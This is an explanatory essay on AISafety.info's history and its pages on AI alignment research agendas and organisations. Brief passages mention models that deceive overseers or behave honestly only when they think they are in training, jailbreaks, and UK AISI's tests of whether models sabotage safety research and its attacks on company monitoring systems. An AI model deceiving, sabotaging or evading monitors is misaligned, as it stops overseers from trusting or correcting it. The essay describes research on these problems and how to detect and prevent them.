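# AISafety.info's overview of AI alignment research agendas

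## What AISafety.info is and how its answers are written

AISafety.info is a free question-and-answer website about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project, and volunteers and paid editors write the site. It was first called Stampy, which is now also the name of the site's chatbot. The site covers hundreds of questions. Newcomers tend to ask early on what people in AI alignment are working on, and three separate pages address that question.

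### Alignment and research agendas

AI alignment is research aimed at getting AI systems to do what their designers and users want. AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* treats it as one of several kinds of safety work. Others include policy and governance, which sets up institutions that push companies and governments towards safe practices, and strategy and forecasting, which models how AI will develop. Someone drafting a law on testing AI models is therefore working on AI safety but not on alignment.

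The site's longer explanation, *What is AI alignment?*, starts with an imaginary machine that has separate parts for its beliefs about the world and its preferences over outcomes. The machine uses its beliefs to predict the result of each available action, then takes the action whose result it most prefers. Alignment is easy to define here because the machine is aligned with you to the extent that its preferences match yours. The stock example of misalignment is a very powerful system with the goal of minimising cancer cases, which it might achieve most effectively by killing all humans.

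Today's language models do not seem to have this structure, as the page's writers admit. Developers train these models to predict human text, then tune them towards replies that human raters scored highly. Nobody knows in detail how the resulting models work, and researchers disagree about whether future systems will resemble the imaginary machine.

That disagreement directly affects what people choose to study. If powerful AI will pursue goals consistently, the mathematics of ideal agents looks urgent. If it will be a larger version of current chatbots, experiments on current chatbots look more promising. A research agenda is a stated set of problems that a person or group works on, with a reason why solving them would help. The introductory essay *AI Risk Intro 2* calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on the nature of their subject or on how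 to approach it. Alignment has no textbook where a student can learn which problems matter, as a settled science does. Newcomers have to choose between groups that would each list different problems, so overviews of the field matter more than they would in a settled science.

### From a Discord bot to a website

In February 2023 the team said that it had been building towards its platform for three years, which puts the start at around 2020. The first product was a bot on Discord, a chat service, and Miles described it in May 2021 on Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). Viewers were leaving more questions under his videos than he had time to answer. Every few hours the bot took one of them from the YouTube comments and posted it in a Discord channel, where members argued about it and wrote a reply. Other members could put a stamp on a reply they thought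 good enough, and once it had collected enough stamps the bot posted it on YouTube. (The name Stampy refers to a stamp-collecting machine in an older video.)

The weight of a member's stamp depended on the stamps their own replies had earned. This rule was circular, much like the one Google first used to rank web pages. Miles's program calculated the scores by solving a system of linear equations, with his own score fixed at one.

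The website grew out of the same volunteer group. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the February 2023 announcement of the first paid writing posts, explains the site's design. Most FAQs are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it. On Stampy's page, clicking a question opened the answer beneath it and brought up related questions to click. To fill the page, the team offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time "distillation", which means condensing existing research and argument into short answers. AISafety.info later announced a second round for July to October 2023, with the same pay and at least five places. It chose the fellows mainly by their work at a three-day writing event in June.

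The soft launch followed on 5 October 2023. According to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 live answers by then and hundreds more in draft. The team wrote the post for LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where many people in AI safety write, because it wanted their criticism before Miles sent his much larger YouTube audience to the site. Its first request was for help finding answers that were factually or logically wrong.

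AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, in a copy from June 2026, says the site is primarily about dangers on the scale of human extinction from future systems that can outsmart humans and that act in ways their designers and users did not intend. Deliberate misuse of an obedient AI and harm from present systems fall outside that focus. The editors aim to inform readers and leave advocacy of particular policies to others. They want the content to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, and where those researchers disagree substantially, "we attempt to represent all of the major positions". This commitment applies to disputes within the field, and the site covers people who doubt the danger altogether mostly by responding to their objections.

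### How a question becomes a page

AISafety.info's guide for the June 2023 event explains how to write an answer. Each question has its own Google document and an entry in a shared database, with a status such as "Not started", "Bulletpoint sketch" or "In progress". A writer picks a question, checks that nobody else has claimed the document or worked on it recently, and registers as main author. The writer can move an old draft below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again. The answer should usually be a few paragraphs long, with links to outside sources.

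An author may use a language model to write the first draft, but must note this in a comment and take responsibility for any fabricated content. The guide warns against using a model this way unless the author knows the subject well enough to catch fabrications.

The draft is then reviewed on Discord. The author tags @feedback to ask for comments and, after a good deal of revision, tags @reviewer to get the answer onto the site. Each published answer had an edit button that linked back to its document, where any reader could comment or suggest changes. None of these steps requires a specialist in the topic to approve the text. The team knew this was a weakness and, at the soft launch, asked experts to advise on their own areas.

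One example is the document for "What is agent foundations?", which opens with the answer in four short paragraphs. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of systems that pursue goals, meant to be done before anyone builds them. The answer explains what an agent is, gives a few research questions (such as which agent designs tolerate human error), and names three frameworks. It ends by noting that some researchers reserve the word "agent" for systems with a long list of abilities, while others apply it to anything that optimises towards a goal in a broad sense.

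Seven related questions follow, including "What is an agent?" and one about versions of decision theory. The entries under "Related" determine which questions open next for a reader on the site.

The scratchpad below them contains a bullet-point attempt at a new version by "Steven", presumably Steven Kaas, who led the writing fellows. He writes that agent foundations was the focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, "until recently". He starts to contrast it with prosaic alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from scaling up today's techniques, but the bullet ends in dots. Another unfinished bullet begins to list reasons for doing the research: clearing up confused concepts, and being able to trust a system because its theory is understood. The document links to MIRI's technical agenda, an essay on why agent foundations matters, and several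 forum and Twitter posts.

The four paragraphs at the top don't mention MIRI or those reasons. A separate question in the related list covers the reasons. A reader who opens only the first answer learns what agent foundations researchers ask but not why anyone thinks the answers would help, and a research agenda needs both.

AISafety.info's editors continue to revise answers after publishing them. In October 2024, the site listed four conditions a danger had to meet to fall within its scope and gave ChatGPT as an example of the present-day systems it did not mean. By June 2026, the editors had merged the four conditions into three, removed the mention of ChatGPT, and added that many smaller risks are also significant.

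### The chatbot

Written answers can only cover common questions, so the team built a chatbot for the rest. The slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) show the project at the planning stage in April 2023, encouraged by a $5,000 bounty for a program that could discuss alignment with newcomers. The developers wanted the chatbot to avoid making things up, cite its sources and match its language to the reader.

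AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* describes how the prototype works. A program collects papers, books and blog posts on alignment and cuts them into pieces of fixed size. A model turns each piece into a string of numbers representing its meaning, and a database stores the result. When a user asks a question, the system finds the pieces closest to it in meaning and puts them in a prompt with instructions on structure and citation. A language model (at first OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo) then writes the answer from those pieces, with links to the sources. Readers can use the links to check the answer, since the model may summarise its sources incorrectly.

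In the prototype, the generated answer always came first, and human-written answers appeared below it as suggested follow-up questions. The chatbot now serves a human-written answer whenever one exists and generates text only when nothing matches, according to a March 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* This makes sense for a question like "what is an agent?", where a good explanation stays useful for years, but less clearly for a question about current research. If the question's wording matches one of the site's own pages, the user would probably get that page, however old it is, rather than a summary of newer papers.

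### Money and staff

In working notes on the scope page, an AISafety.info editor planned another article on who writes and funds the site. Most of the publicly available figures come from funders and the team's own appeals.

The fullest early account is *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's 2023 funding application on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money. The team reported receiving about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for writing fellowships. Five fellows at the advertised rate cost $37,500 for three months, so each grant paid for roughly one round. A third funder, Lightspeed Grants, had offered $75,000 for another round. Miles was to oversee quality, Kaas led a remote group of five to ten fellows, and the software developers worked in their free time. Asked about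 readership, Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors over the previous 30 days and added that this was little indication of longer-term traffic.

The application also describes how the project could do harm. It could spread views that are common in the AI safety community but might turn out to be wrong, or it could convince readers that AI will be powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard.

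Later grants were of similar size. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* report lists $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that had built or helped maintain about fifteen projects, including AISafety.info, so the grant was not for the site alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $47,000 for AI Safety Info and lists $60,000 beside it in parentheses for speculation grants, which the fund pays out before its main decision. The two amounts can overlap, so adding them could overstate what the project received.

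By 2026 the project was short of money. AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal still online in May 2026, opens with "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was down to a skeleton crew, which had committed to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. The team asked for $40,000, enough for three to four months at roughly the old rate of spending. Donations stood at $375 in February 2026 and $395 in May. The appeal does not mention the writing fellowships, but the general donation page, AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, still asked for money to continue them.

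A team of that size can keep a website running, but keeping several hundred answers up to date is much more work. Pages about current research go out of date fastest.

### Finding the pages on research agendas

Readers at the soft launch had two main complaints. One reader, who claimed no expertise in AI, objected that the introduction for beginners opened by calling AI systems "increasingly capable" without saying what they were capable of or how they would attain superhuman skill. The same reader found the pop-up definitions excessive, because the site underlined a term like AGI (artificial general intelligence) every time it occurred. Kaas, who posts as Steven K, replied that a site for all audiences has to balance gaps in the argument against length, and agreed that a little more text would help in this case. He was more hesitant about the definitions, since a reader who meets an unexplained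 term may not realise that an earlier instance had the link.

The other complaint was about navigation. Closing a question left all the questions opened beneath it on the screen, so the page grew more cluttered with every click, and nothing showed which question had led to which. Some questions seemed to appear at random. Kaas agreed that this was confusing and said the team already planned to change it. He thought any truly random entries would be a bug.

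Duplication added to the difficulty, as the site's table of contents in December 2023 listed six overlapping questions that each asked for some kind of overview of alignment work. Three pages are relevant to research agendas. "Alignment research", the overview page, sorts the field into four kinds of work. "What are some AI alignment research agendas currently being pursued?" is an older list of agendas, and "What is everyone working on in AI alignment?" covers the field by research group. In February 2023, the team counted this last type of page, an overview of each organisation's work, among its "canonical living documents", which editors would keep current.

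The front page now links to only one of the three. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* entry preserves the page as it stood on 20 March 2026. The page opened with a warning that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction, followed by short arguments and a box for asking Stampy questions. Further down were four "advanced sections", including "Alignment research", subtitled "Technical approaches to AI alignment". The page did not link to either of the lists.

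## The overview page: four kinds of alignment research

In a copy from 6 October 2024, AISafety.info's *Alignment research* covers the field in under 600 words, with one heading each for agent foundations, prosaic alignment, interpretability and brain-based AI. The page describes these as "a few broad domains that the field has worked on" and leaves most of the explanation to separate concept pages.

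### Agent foundations

The overview page's case for agent foundations is that theory should come before application wherever safety is critical. Researchers in this group want formal proofs and look for mathematical definitions of concepts like optimisation, goals, embeddedness and counterfactuals (what would happen if an agent acted differently). They have no agreed paradigm, so they rely heavily on analogy.

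Embeddedness is probably the least familiar item on that list. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choices are part of that world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a full model of it, and she is made of the same material, so she can alter herself or break.

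Standard theory describes agents like Alexei. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI sits outside its environment, and no computer could run it. Any AI that people build will be part of its environment, as Emmy is.

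Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty using a problem that looks trivial. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that can refer to its own source code. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

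Given enough time to search, this program always takes the $5. Call the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" P. If a proof of P exists, the program will find it and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". So the program proves P and takes the $5.

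The example shows that more thinking won't always correct a mistake, since here the agent makes the mistake only if it has enough time to think. It doesn't predict a failure in any product, because practical AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs like this. The usual method with probabilities also fails, because an agent that already knows it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero to calculate what taking it would bring.

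This puzzle belongs to decision theory, one of four problems into which Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject. The others are how an agent can model a world bigger than itself, how it can build a smarter successor that keeps its goals, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it. *Agent foundations*, a list of open questions on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of how hard it is to state a goal, even one that sounds as precise as "maximise the number of diamond atoms". If the programmers define a diamond atom in terms of classical physics and the AI then discovers quantum mechanics, its goal may no longer refer to anything. The list also includes the question of whether some simple kind of agent would let people correct its goals without either resisting the correction or trying to bring it about.

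Work on these questions continues on a small scale. The 2025 Shallow Review, a yearly index of technical AI safety agendas, lists ten papers under agent foundations on its *Theory* page and lists closely related agendas, such as natural abstractions, separately. The field's name is also unsettled. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* covers a discussion about what the field is, started by Dovetail, a group doing mathematical research on AI agents, and finds no agreement in the replies.

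### Prosaic alignment

AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that prosaic alignment's bet on scaling has a practical advantage because it lets researchers test their proposals on existing AI systems. The overview page's example is research into how simpler AI systems could help people oversee more advanced ones.

Scalable oversight addresses a weakness in some current alignment methods, which depend on people judging a model's output. People won't be able to do that reliably once the model is much smarter than they are. Most of the proposals in AISafety.info's *What is scalable oversight?* therefore use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems.

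Iterated distillation and amplification is one of the older proposals, and AISafety.info's *What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?* goes through it in stages:

1. Groups of human experts train an agent by demonstrating a task and giving feedback, splitting the task up if it is too complex.
2. The trained agent now holds the experts' combined skill. This is the distillation step.
3. The developers make many copies of the agent. Working together, the copies can handle a task that is too hard for one of them by dividing it into pieces that each can do or check. This is the amplification step.
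4. The group of copies trains a second agent, which should be better than any of them, and the process repeats.

The original explanation, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives people a larger part. It describes amplification as a person getting more done by directing AI helpers, much as a chief executive delegates to a large team. In AISafety.info's version, the copies take over the teaching after the first round. Without a person in every round to supply human judgement, safety depends on the first agent's values surviving each round of training.

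OpenAI tested the idea on simple problems, using an algorithm as the teacher to avoid the complications of using a real person, according to OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*. AISafety.info reports that amplification needed tens of thousands of training examples where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions, but used about twice as much computation per question. The experiment assumed that the problems could be broken into pieces. It did not establish whether people can do this with interesting real-world tasks, which the proposal depends on.

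More recent work tries to measure how far oversight can scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player has an Elo score, like a chess rating, which depends on its general intelligence but levels off at two points. The framework uses the two players' abilities to calculate the probability that oversight succeeds. Other groups are building tools for oversight. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, including problems about debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes work at the research group Transluce to train agents that find the situations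 in which another model fails.

The November 2025 copy of AISafety.info's scalable oversight page lists two criticisms: researchers can't properly test these methods until AI generally exceeds human ability, and some critics think the work mainly makes AI more capable rather than safer. The first criticism will weaken as models overtake people at more tasks, but the second won't.

### Interpretability

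Even a good overseer may see only a model's answers, and a deceptive model could give answers that look fine. Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. According to the overview page, their work might help alignment by spotting dangerous goals, preventing deception and making certain kinds of regulation possible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in a 2025 essay that developers can now find "jailbreaks" (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) only by chance or by trial and error. If they could see what knowledge a model contains, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

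One method is to find which parts of an input most influenced the model's output. For an image, the result is a map that highlights those parts. AISafety.info's *What is interpretability and what approaches are there?* describes a classifier that seemed to recognise horses. The map showed that it relied on a photographer's name in the corner, because that photographer mostly took pictures of horses. But many common methods of this kind produce nearly the same map after someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, so the maps alone are weak evidence of what a model is doing.

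Another approach is to study a network neuron by neuron and describe it as a collection of circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable computation. This would be easier if each neuron stood for one thing, but many don't. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers generated many images that strongly activate neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. If these neurons detected something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, the images should also have included other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets.

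The usual explanation is superposition. In this account, each feature is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the directions must be exactly perpendicular, n neurons can represent only n features, but if slight overlap is acceptable, they can represent up to roughly exp(C × n), where C depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. Real networks may not come near this limit. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because polysemanticity is the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things, and superposition is one of several possible explanations for it.

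Circuits are harder to trace when neurons encode several features. If two neurons each encode five features, a single connection between them affects 25 pairs of features, and researchers can't tell from its strength alone which pair matters at a given moment.

In 2023 Anthropic reported progress with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that translate a model's mixed activity into a larger set of signals. Few of these signals are active at once, and each seems to correspond to a single feature. AISafety.info records that Christopher Olah of Anthropic then called superposition "primarily an engineering problem", while Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, was more sceptical. A 2024 method called SHIFT used the autoencoders to analyse whole computations in language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The sceptics have since gained some support. *Shallow review of technical AI safety,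 2025* includes a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team of negative results when it put sparse autoencoders to practical use. The team decided to give them lower priority.

The overview page cautions that researchers who understand how a model works through interpretability research can also use that knowledge to build stronger models, which would leave less time before AI becomes dangerous. The page doesn't weigh this risk against the benefit. Critics of scalable oversight make almost the same complaint, but a newcomer who reads only the overview would think that interpretability is the only one of the four kinds of alignment research that carries this risk.

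### Brain-based approaches

The human brain already has human values, so an AI modelled on it might be easier to align. The last group on the overview page is based on this hope, though its three members have little else in common.

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software, cell by cell and connection by connection. AISafety.info's *What is "whole brain emulation"?* describes a hypothetical emulation running at a million times normal speed, which would do more than a century of thinking in an hour. The appeal for alignment, according to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, is that emulated researchers could work on the problem much faster than living ones, and that there may be more reason to trust a copied person than a language model.

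The main worry about whole brain emulation is the effect of partial progress. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares the question to guessing, in 1900, whether the first flying machine would flap its wings. Someone who had built most of a mechanical bird might have learned enough to build a simpler aeroplane first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that finishing an emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because other developers could use the partial results to make AI more capable. As of 2024, the economist Robin Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap forms of general AI.

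Shard theory is Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how people acquire values. They think that values come from reinforcement, starting in infancy. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. A person has many shards, and behaviour emerges from a kind of negotiation among them.

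On his website, TurnTrout, Turner objects that classical arguments about AI risk assume an AI will have a single goal. He thinks both people and AIs are better described as having many goals that depend on the situation. In the plan described in AISafety.info's *What is shard theory?*, researchers would use interpretability tools to see which shards a language model has, then reinforce the ones they want, such as a willingness to accept correction. This requires tools that can find a value inside a model, and problems with sparse autoencoders suggest that such tools are some way off.

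In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025 and plans for 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. Nobody knows how it works yet, but Byrnes expects that someone will eventually copy or reinvent it. He sees this as a danger and wants to know beforehand how to make the result safe.

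The overview page's other caution, in a footnote here, is that an AI with a broadly brain-like structure could still have a very different reward function, the part that determines what counts as good or bad for the learner. Byrnes considers this the central problem. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he writes that the programmers of a brain-like AI can put any reward function they like in the code, and that the wrong one would produce a system "callously indifferent to human welfare". Which reward function would be right is an open problem, so Byrnes has spent much of his time on how the brain's reward system gives rise to human social instincts.

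The footnote's warning applies unevenly across the group. It hardly applies to a faithful emulation, which would inherit the values of the person it copied, good or bad. Byrnes studies brain-like AI because he thinks other people will build it. He does not recommend it as an easier route to alignment, although the overview's introduction to the group makes it sound that way.

### Do the four groups hold up?

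The four headings sort research by different criteria. Agent foundations and prosaic alignment differ over how much researchers can assume about future AI. Interpretability is a set of methods, and "brain-based" describes where an idea came from. A project can easily fit two headings.

Interpretability is the clearest case of overlap, because researchers practise it mostly on today's neural networks, which prosaic alignment also studies. Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* lists understanding what models are "thinking" alongside other topics about current systems. *My research agenda and work*, a 2026 post by a former computational neuroscientist, sorts most alignment work into two categories, prosaic alignment and agent foundations, but notes many exceptions. One exception is the post's own agenda, which is to predict how developers will add human-like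 memory and planning to language models. On the overview page, it could go under prosaic alignment or brain-based AI.

AISafety.info's editors have also had difficulty classifying shard theory. The overview page classifies it as brain-based, but the site's working document on agent foundations lists it as a framework for that field, next to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism (a theory of probability for agents that can't model their whole world). In practice, the research uses interpretability tools on language models trained with current methods, so this small programme could arguably go under all four headings.

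The text is also dated. It explains the need for interpretability by describing "the most powerful systems in 2023", which was already out of date in the October 2024 copy. The point about opaque models still holds, but a reader can't tell which other statements were written with 2023 in mind. The concept pages have had more attention. In October 2024, *What is scalable oversight?* still cited OpenAI's superalignment project as an example of work at leading companies, but the editors had removed that sentence by November 2025.

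The best argument for the four groups is that a newcomer can remember them. The theory section of the 2025 Shallow Review alone has nine entries, including "High-Actuation Spaces" and "Asymptotic guarantees", and someone new to alignment would struggle to say how they differ. "Prove things first", "work with what we have", "look inside" and "learn from the brain" are easy to tell apart, even if actual projects combine them. The overview also promises only a few broad domains, so overlap doesn't contradict it, but a sentence telling readers to expect overlap would have been easy to add.

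## The two lists of who works on what, and how old they are

The overview page sorts research by kind, while AISafety.info's two lists summarise what particular people and groups do. The lists are more practical for a newcomer, who can use them to find someone's papers to read or a group to apply to. They are also easier to check than a claim that interpretability will help prevent deception, because anyone can open a group's website and see what it works on.

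### The agenda list

An October 2024 copy of AISafety.info's *What are some AI alignment research agendas currently being pursued?* has ten short entries. The first covers the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI and is best known for iterated distillation and amplification. ARC works on eliciting latent knowledge. A model may contain information that it leaves out of its answers, for instance because it has learned to give answers that people like, and ARC is looking for a method that makes it report that information honestly.

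AISafety.info's *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* adds the complication that the model may not use human concepts. If it represents the world in terms of atoms where a person would use tables and chairs, even an honest report would need to be translated. One approach is to work out how the model normally produces a certain kind of output, then look for cases where it produces the same output in another way. This doesn't require asking the model anything.

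Several other entries also concern supervision. OpenAI had models summarise books in pieces and then summarise the summaries, to extend human oversight to long texts. Ought, a research organisation, was looking for ways to break hard-to-check tasks into easier-to-check ones. Redwood Research was trying to stop GPT-3 from ever continuing a text with violence, because a method that worked might later let developers build in other rules, such as "don't be deceitful".

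According to his entry, Chris Olah moved from studying vision models to studying large language models at Anthropic, which wanted to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project tested whether language models become easier to understand if they learn to write out their thoughts. At CHAI, Stuart Russell's team worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people value by watching what they do. Stuart Armstrong's company Aligned AI studied how an AI can extend a concept from familiar situations to new ones. Armstrong believed that solving this would be "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment.

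The last two entries are one sentence each. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI, and Vanessa Kosoy and others work on "the learning-theoretic agenda". A newcomer can guess what the first means, but not the second. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that learn, and it includes infra-Bayesianism.

The page has no date, so the only way to estimate its age is from its contents. It says Aligned AI had "recently launched", and Thomas and Eli's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* puts the company's start in February 2022. The OpenAI entry mentions book summaries but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and the Anthropic entry doesn't mention Claude. An editor might have left out the chatbots as irrelevant, but "recently launched" would only have been accurate for a short time. The text most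 likely dates from 2022, but it was still online two years later with "currently" in its title.

By then the site had a newer account of at least one group. AISafety.info's *What is Redwood Research's agenda?*, also in an October 2024 copy, describes the violence project in the past tense. It explains that the project used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make the model fail, then train it on those failures. Redwood wanted models reliable enough for tasks where a single failure would be catastrophic. The page gives more prominence to causal scrubbing, a test for theories about how a model works. If a theory implies that certain neurons don't matter for recognising dogs, researchers replace those neurons' activity with their activity on another, randomly chosen input. If the model then stops recognising dogs, the theory was wrong.

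### The organisation list

A May 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?* has 27 entries: 18 independent research groups, 5 academic groups, 3 companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and 1 defunct institute. Each has a paragraph and a link to its website. Their work varies widely. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk uses game theory to study conflicts in which AI agents might deliberately cause great suffering, while Timaeus looks for "phase transitions", points in training where a model seems to change how it thinks.

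The paragraphs give little idea of how large each organization is. The Alignment Research Center's entry is about as long as Google DeepMind's, though the center had five full-time researchers, including Christiano, in September 2026.

The organisation list is newer than the agenda list. Its editors noted that the team behind Elicit, an AI research assistant, split off from Ought in September 2023, and that Encultured AI, which had been making a video game for testing safety ideas, turned to healthcare in 2024. They moved Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, under the heading for defunct organisations. The latest date on the page is June 2024, in the entry on MIRI's move from technical research to advocacy and governance.

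This fits the team's February 2023 plan to keep such pages current as "living documents". The plan seems to have worked for a little over a year. By May 2026 the list was almost two years out of date, and AI had changed a great deal in that time.

### How the entries hold up

MIRI's entry is still accurate, except that it says MIRI "is pivoting", a change it finished long ago. In a newsletter from mid-2026, MIRI reports that since changing its strategy in 2024 it has been telling policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and "the need for a global halt". It still does research, but on governance. Its Technical Governance Team had six new papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference, and in late 2025 it published a sample treaty to show that a halt is feasible. The agenda list, by contrast, would direct someone who wants to do technical alignment research to MIRI,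 which has largely stopped doing it.

The entry for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also describes its origins correctly. METR began as an ARC project called ARC Evals, according to *Paul Christiano*, METR's profile of its former adviser.

The entry for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself is harder to judge. It lists three topics: eliciting latent knowledge, iterated distillation and amplification, and a framework for "formal heuristic arguments" about what neural networks do. The formal work has since become ARC's focus. On its website, ARC says it now works on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, which it considers the most promising approach to the wider agenda set out in its report on eliciting latent knowledge.

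One way to estimate how often a network produces a certain output is to run it on many random inputs and count. ARC wants to estimate the figure from the network's internal workings instead, and to do it better than sampling can. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano points out that this is far off for large models. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

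The plan is to find explanations for a model's behaviour during training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. The new work connects to the old problem of getting models to report what they know, because a good enough explanation of a model's truthfulness would reveal if it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. ARC also needs finding that explanation to be not much harder than finding the behaviour was in the first place, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks this is worth attempting because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. These are a founder's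 guesses in a post that also advertises jobs, though 10% is a low figure to give potential applicants.

None of this is in the organisation list, and an update in 2025 might soon have been out of date. The Alignment Research Center reports, in a copy of its blog from November 2026, that its agenda has "developed quite a bit" over about 15 months.

According to an undated entry in the agenda list, Christiano leads ARC's research. This was wrong in the October 2024 copy, because he had left that year to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, so the entry would be correct again today.

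The company entries are vaguer, so they are harder to get wrong. OpenAI's alignment work "focuses on human feedback, scalable oversight, and automating alignment research", and the list mentions automating alignment research only for OpenAI. But Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment project, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was automating alignment research too. Anthropic set AI agents to look for ways of fixing alignment failures such as deception, and scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance it closed. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic's entry accurately lists interpretability, automated red-teaming (using AI to search for a model's weaknesses) and a few training methods, but it doesn't mention that the company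 uses AI agents to do alignment research.

The OpenAI entry also predates the company's reorganisation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, says that it controls the business and that a committee of its board oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Christiano joined both the board and the committee in 2026. A reader deciding whether to work on safety at OpenAI might want to know this, though a list of research topics can reasonably leave it out.

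Conjecture's entry is out of date. The May 2026 copy still lists Connor Leahy as chief executive and describes the company as building "Cognitive Emulations", systems meant to reason in human-like steps that people can follow. But Leahy had announced in March that Conjecture was winding down, and had joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk. A reader who followed the link to the company's website would not have learned this. In a June 2026 copy, Conjecture's *Our Story* page still describes a dedicated team working on Cognitive Emulation, and its newest article is from December 2024. The appeal of this kind of list is that readers can easily check an entry by following its link, but that check can fail when a group winds down, because there may be nobody left to update the website.

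### Who is missing

The largest gap is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and also does and funds alignment research. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 projects under its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. It has released a software library for experiments in AI control, which means getting useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. It has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

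The institute was already about seven months old in June 2024, so its age doesn't fully explain the omission. The editors may have thought of it as a policy body. AISafety.info has a separate list, *What is everyone working on in AI governance?*, with a place for institutions that governments have set up. Treating the institute as a policy body would have been reasonable when it was new, but it now funds more alignment projects than the organisation list has entries.

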